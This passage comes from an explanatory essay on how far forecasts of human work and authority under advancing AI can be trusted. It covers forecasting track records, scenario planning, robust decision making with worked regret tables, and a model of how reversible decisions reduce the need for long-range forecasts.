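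In *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), Bernard and Eva Vivalt consider near-term forecasting records informative but fragile when applied to a different domain. Forecasts of human authority in 2126 differ from the cash-grant evidence in both domain and time horizon, and no study shows how much the two differences together reduce accuracy.

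### Recent forecasts about AI

AI forecasts have gone wrong over much shorter periods. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, as well as nearer-term events that would show sooner who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the early questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On the four questions about AI, progress was faster than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

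One of the four questions was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, which gives Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

The experts' smaller error fits Treisman's idea that specialists do better when causes are fairly regular. But the four questions provide less evidence than they seem to, because the same improvement in language models affected all of them. People also sometimes overestimate AI, as the 1964 prediction of high-IQ machines shows.

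Forecasters who follow AI full time have also revised their dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its forecasters now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a major deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the most bullish of them put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

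A large revision can be good forecasting if the evidence has changed as much as the forecast. Here the main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, which is directly relevant but a narrow basis for such a big change. The group will have a useful track record within about a year, when the questions resolve.

Forecasts about human roles should change less than forecasts about AI. In an earlier example, a forecaster gave an 80% chance of a labour share below 20% in 2075 if full automation arrives by 2050, and 5% if it does not. If news about AI raised their probability of full automation from 50% to 80%, their overall forecast would rise from 42.5% to 65%. The 80% and 5% forecasts would stay the same, because faster AI research is not evidence about what employers or voters would do afterwards.

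### Weight at 10, 25, 50 and 100 years

None of these studies measures how much to trust a forecast about human roles, so any weights are a judgement. The weights below are for forecasts by well-informed people about slow-changing laws and institutions. Suppose such a person gives a 70% chance that a country will let AI systems own property by some date, while the record of comparable legal changes suggests 20%. For simplicity, both figures stay the same however far away the date is.

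| Years ahead | Weight on the forecast | Combined probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 60% | Experts and simple models both have fair records |
| 25 | 50% | 45% | Skill is clear on some subjects and slight on others |
| 50 | 25% | 33% | No model is well calibrated, and only projections exist for experts |
| 100 or more | 10% or less | 25% or less | Nobody has a scored record |

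The weight given to a 25-year forecast should depend on its subject. Nuclear specialists' forecasts had half the error of the base rate, while border specialists' forecasts had only about an eighth less error than the base rate. Forecasts about AI capabilities deserve less weight than the table suggests, because people did badly at predicting them over three years. A ten-year forecast about AI capabilities probably deserves no more weight than a 25-year forecast about borders.

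Anyone who dismisses a prediction that human work will disappear by 2126 should be equally doubtful of a prediction that it will survive. For forecasts a century ahead, people disagree about which cases are comparable, so the 20% figure could easily be 5% or 60%. Confidence in the premises of a theorem such as Restrepo's should fall the further ahead it is applied, even though the theorem itself remains valid.

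Weak long-range forecasts do less harm when people can change course. *Prediction* (2020) models a decision-maker who adjusts to a changing environment, and finds that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even if adjusting is costly and the distant future is very uncertain. A government that can retrain workers or rewrite its tax code every few years may gain more from a good five-year forecast than from a slightly better forecast for 2126. This applies much less to decisions the government cannot reverse, such as giving up the power to overrule machines.

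## Scenarios and decisions that do not depend on a single forecast

Governments have to make policy without good estimates of how likely different futures are. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate electrically, and another expected rising productivity to make three hours a long day's work. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) conclude from these predictions that a varied set may include something close to the truth, even if nobody can pick it out in advance.

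The term *deep uncertainty* refers to cases where experts don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how good those outcomes would be. The future of human work is such a case, because economists disagree about whether machines will ever run out of tasks to learn, and some people would welcome a world without jobs, while others dread it.

### Delphi and scenario planning

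Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to combine expert judgements. Experts answer questions separately, read one another's anonymous answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity stops the group from deferring to its most eminent members.

A Delphi panel in 1964 made eight projections for the year 2000, and seven were wrong. The panel expected mining on the Moon, a universal language and the "high-IQ" machines mentioned earlier. Lempert and colleagues think the Delphi method goes wrong when it pushes experts to agree on the most likely future instead of describing many possible ones. Suppose half a panel expects a labour share of 50% in 2075 and the other half expects 10%. If they compromise on 30%, they describe a future that none of them expected, and a policy designed for it might not suit a labour share of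 either 50% or 10%.

*Scenario planning* preserves such disagreements. Planners start from a decision, list the forces that could affect it, and choose the ones that are both important and uncertain. They turn combinations of these into three or four stories, check that each is consistent, and test their plans against all of them. They may also list early signs that a particular story is coming true. For example, a government deciding how to fund pensions might ask whether machines will take over the last bottleneck work, and whether many people or only a few will own the machines. The possible answers combine into four stories. In one, most people live on dividends, and in another, wages have collapsed and a few families own nearly everything.

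In the best-known success of scenario planning, the oil company Shell responded quickly when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a scenario. This is weak evidence for scenario planning, because nobody knows what Shell would have done without it, and companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that didn't help. Scenario writers also rarely give probabilities, so events cannot prove them wrong. A better test would randomly assign planning teams to use scenarios or not, then compare how well they coped with later surprises.

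Vivid stories can also seem more likely than they are, because extra detail makes a story easier to imagine but less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about a 33% chance. Lempert and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are drawn to stories about a single dramatic event rather than slow change. Planners may therefore pay too much attention to a sudden takeover by machines and too little to a gradual transfer of decisions to them.

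*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) warns that popular fiction can focus people's attention on extreme or implausible futures, and that its writers are rarely held accountable for misleading people. Avin sees more promise in workshops and role-plays, provided they are realistic and use good data. A role-play can reveal reactions that a single writer would have missed, but it can't show how likely those reactions are.

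Any small set of scenarios is also somewhat arbitrary, including those in recent work on AI that looks beyond 2050. In 2026 Jones and Tonetti simulated the economy to 2075 under a few assumptions about how fast machines improve, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about life expectancy in 2100 after slow and rapid AI progress. A government that planned only for these cases might be unprepared if progress was rapid until 2040 and then stalled.

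### Looking 500 to 1,000 years ahead

In 1999 the nonprofit Foundation for the Future began holding seminars, called Humanity 3000, on the next thousand years. *Humanity 3000* (Inayatullah, 2012), based on a report for the foundation, reviews methods of forecasting 500 to 1,000 years ahead. It recommends combining several methods and examining the beliefs that support visible trends. It also advises forecasters to study as many years of the past as they hope to forecast, and to look for large patterns in the history of civilisations. A forecast about human authority in 2526 would therefore begin with who held authority in 1526 and what people thought justified it.

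Inayatullah also wants forecasters to concentrate on changes in how people understand the world. If people stopped sorting minds into human and machine, for example, the question "Will humans govern in 2526?" might no longer have a clear answer.

These recommendations rest on a comparison of methods, a reading of the literature and critical theory, not on quantitative studies. They are sensible precautions against narrow thinking, but nobody has shown that they make forecasts more accurate.

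In an essay on the seminars, Inayatullah warns that when people look so far ahead, their hopes can pass for predictions, and discussion tends to drift back to current problems and recent discoveries. At the time, some expected genetics to move within a generation from preventing disease to redesigning people, but 27 years later it has not. Forecasters in 2026 could make the same mistake with AI.

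Some of the participants later joined an expert panel for The Millennium Project's *Very long range scenarios*. In the first of two rounds, the panel judged how important and plausible various influences on humanity were, how much policy could affect them, and how they might develop over 100, 500 and 1,000 years. Like a Delphi study, such a panel can collect a wide range of ideas, but agreement among its members would not show they were right.

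### Testing policies in many simulated futures

Lempert and colleagues propose a method called *robust decision making*, which aims to improve decisions rather than predictions (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). Instead of writing a few stories about the future, analysts simulate hundreds to millions of futures. They use a computer to find the futures in which a policy fails, then redesign the policy and test it again. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

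They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. For policy $j$ in future $f$,

$$\text{Regret}(j,f) = \max_{j'} \text{Performance}(j',f) - \text{Performance}(j,f).$$

The 2003 study tested the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Its simple model covered a rich region and a poor one, and the researchers judged results by four measures that gave different weight to the environment and to the poor region. They began with 16 policies that sped up the spread of cleaner technology by a fixed amount. All 16 failed badly in many futures by at least one measure. The modest policies did too little when the economy grew much faster than technology became cleaner, and the ambitious ones wasted money when the problem would largely have gone away without them.

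The researchers then tried an emissions target that had to be met whatever the cost. This did better, but the computer found a future in which cleaner technology cost the poor region about ten times as much as in the past, and the target wrecked its economy. Their next policy relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost went above 1% of output. It did well in nearly all futures but failed in some. In the worst, people were extremely sensitive to pollution, and epidemics devastated the poor region.

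The study also shows why three or four scenarios may not be enough. One of the modest policies did well in all three futures that the researchers based on a well-known set of scenarios, but it could fail catastrophically when they slightly changed the assumptions behind one of those futures.

Robust decision making depends on testing policies against a varied enough set of futures. If citizens can vote out a bad government in every modeled future, the analysis will not reveal policies that would fail if voters lost that power. Analysts studying human roles would have to deliberately include futures in which voters have lost it.

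### Sharing income in three futures

An invented example shows how regret differs from *expected value*, the probability-weighted average result. A government must choose how people will share income in 2075. The table gives a household's yearly income in thousands of dollars if it owns no capital, with the regret in brackets. The example assumes that a tax on capital discourages some investment and that public ownership discourages more.

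| Policy | High labour share | Low labour share | Near-zero labour share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 100 (0) | 50 (15) | 5 (75) | 75 |
| Tax on capital | 85 (15) | 65 (0) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Public ownership of capital | 50 (50) | 60 (5) | 80 (0) | 50 |

The tax's largest regret is 40, the lowest of any option, so a government that wanted to limit its worst mistake would choose the tax. If it chose by expected value instead, its choice would depend on how probable each scenario is.

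| Chances of a high, low and near-zero labour share | Wages only | Tax on capital | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | **80.5** | 76.5 | 55 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 66 | **70** | 59 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 37.5 | 56.5 | **68** |

Each policy has the highest expected income under one set of beliefs. In the first row, it is the wages-only policy, despite a 10% chance of leaving the household with $5,000 a year. Someone who thinks extreme poverty is much worse than the dollar figures indicate would need to give low incomes extra weight.

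Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret doesn't require stating probabilities, but deciding which futures to include can involve judging how likely they are. If the government dismissed a near-zero labour share as impossible, wages only and the tax would both have a maximum regret of 15, so the rule would rank them equally. Lempert and colleagues note that the rule can also give too much weight to very unlikely disasters, and that people can manipulate it by misstating their beliefs. They therefore look for options with small regret across many futures and several sets of values, instead of judging each option only by its worst case.

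They use probabilities only at the end, to work out how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy. In the example, suppose a high labour share is always three and a half times as likely as a low one, as in the first row of the second table. The wages-only policy then has the highest expected income if the chance of a near-zero labour share is below about 19%. The tax is best between 19% and 41%, and public ownership is best above that. Two people who put the chance at 25% and 35% could therefore agree on the tax without settling their disagreement.

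A flexible policy might do better than all three. Suppose the government starts with a very low tax on capital and raises it automatically as the labour share falls. The household's incomes would then be 95, 65 and 65, and the largest regret would be only 15. But this works only if the government can still collect the higher tax after the labour share has fallen. If the owners of the machines had gained enough power by then to block it, the household might be almost as poor as under wages only.

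### When plans can change

How far ahead a government needs to see depends on how easily it can change its plans. In *Prediction*, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen model a decision-maker who chooses a number $X$ in each period, such as a tax rate. The ideal value, $\theta$, changes over time. The loss in each period is

$$\tfrac12\left[(X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2 + \alpha\,(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2\right],$$

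where $\alpha$ measures how costly it is to adjust. Because the cost depends on the square of the change, raising a tax by ten points at once costs ten times as much as raising it by one point in each of ten periods. This gives early warnings an advantage.

Even so, short-run forecasts usually matter more. Millner and Heyen compare horizons by imagining a decision-maker with a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy to divide among them. The best division puts most of it on the next one to four periods and very little beyond ten, even when adjustment is very costly. A period is the time between forecast updates, so ten periods could be ten months or several decades. Long-run accuracy matters less because new forecasts keep arriving. An error in today's forecast for 2060 does little harm if a good forecast in 2058 leaves time to correct it.

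The result depends on being able to adjust later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, gives the example of a farmer who has only one chance to choose the season's crops. Millner and Heyen do not model irreversible choices, but their formulas can show how much reversibility matters. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 3, which they consider fairly large, and that each period counts 5% less than the one before. Expectations about conditions ten or more periods ahead then get about 0.2% of the total weight if the decision-maker can change $X$ in every period, but 60% if the decision-maker must choose $X$ once and keep it for ever.

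The model fits choices that can be revised later, such as a tax rate, but not a decision to give machines the power to block any later change, because no one could then correct a mistake. Long-range forecasts therefore matter most for irreversible decisions about human authority, but the record of past forecasts suggests that they are least reliable for those decisions.

The model has two other limits. It assumes that the decision-maker's actions do not affect the conditions being forecast, which is reasonable for a household or small firm but not for a government whose laws influence how AI develops. It also treats a mistake of a given size as equally harmful in every future, although a tax rate that is ten percentage points too low would do far more harm when most people have no wages.

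A government can often postpone an irreversible decision or make it temporary. For example, a law that let AI systems own property could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. The government would give up some benefits of a permanent law for the chance to learn from experience. But waiting can be irreversible too, if rivals or the owners of machines become too powerful to regulate in the meantime. And an expiry date protects human authority only if legislators can still take the property rights away when the ten years are up.
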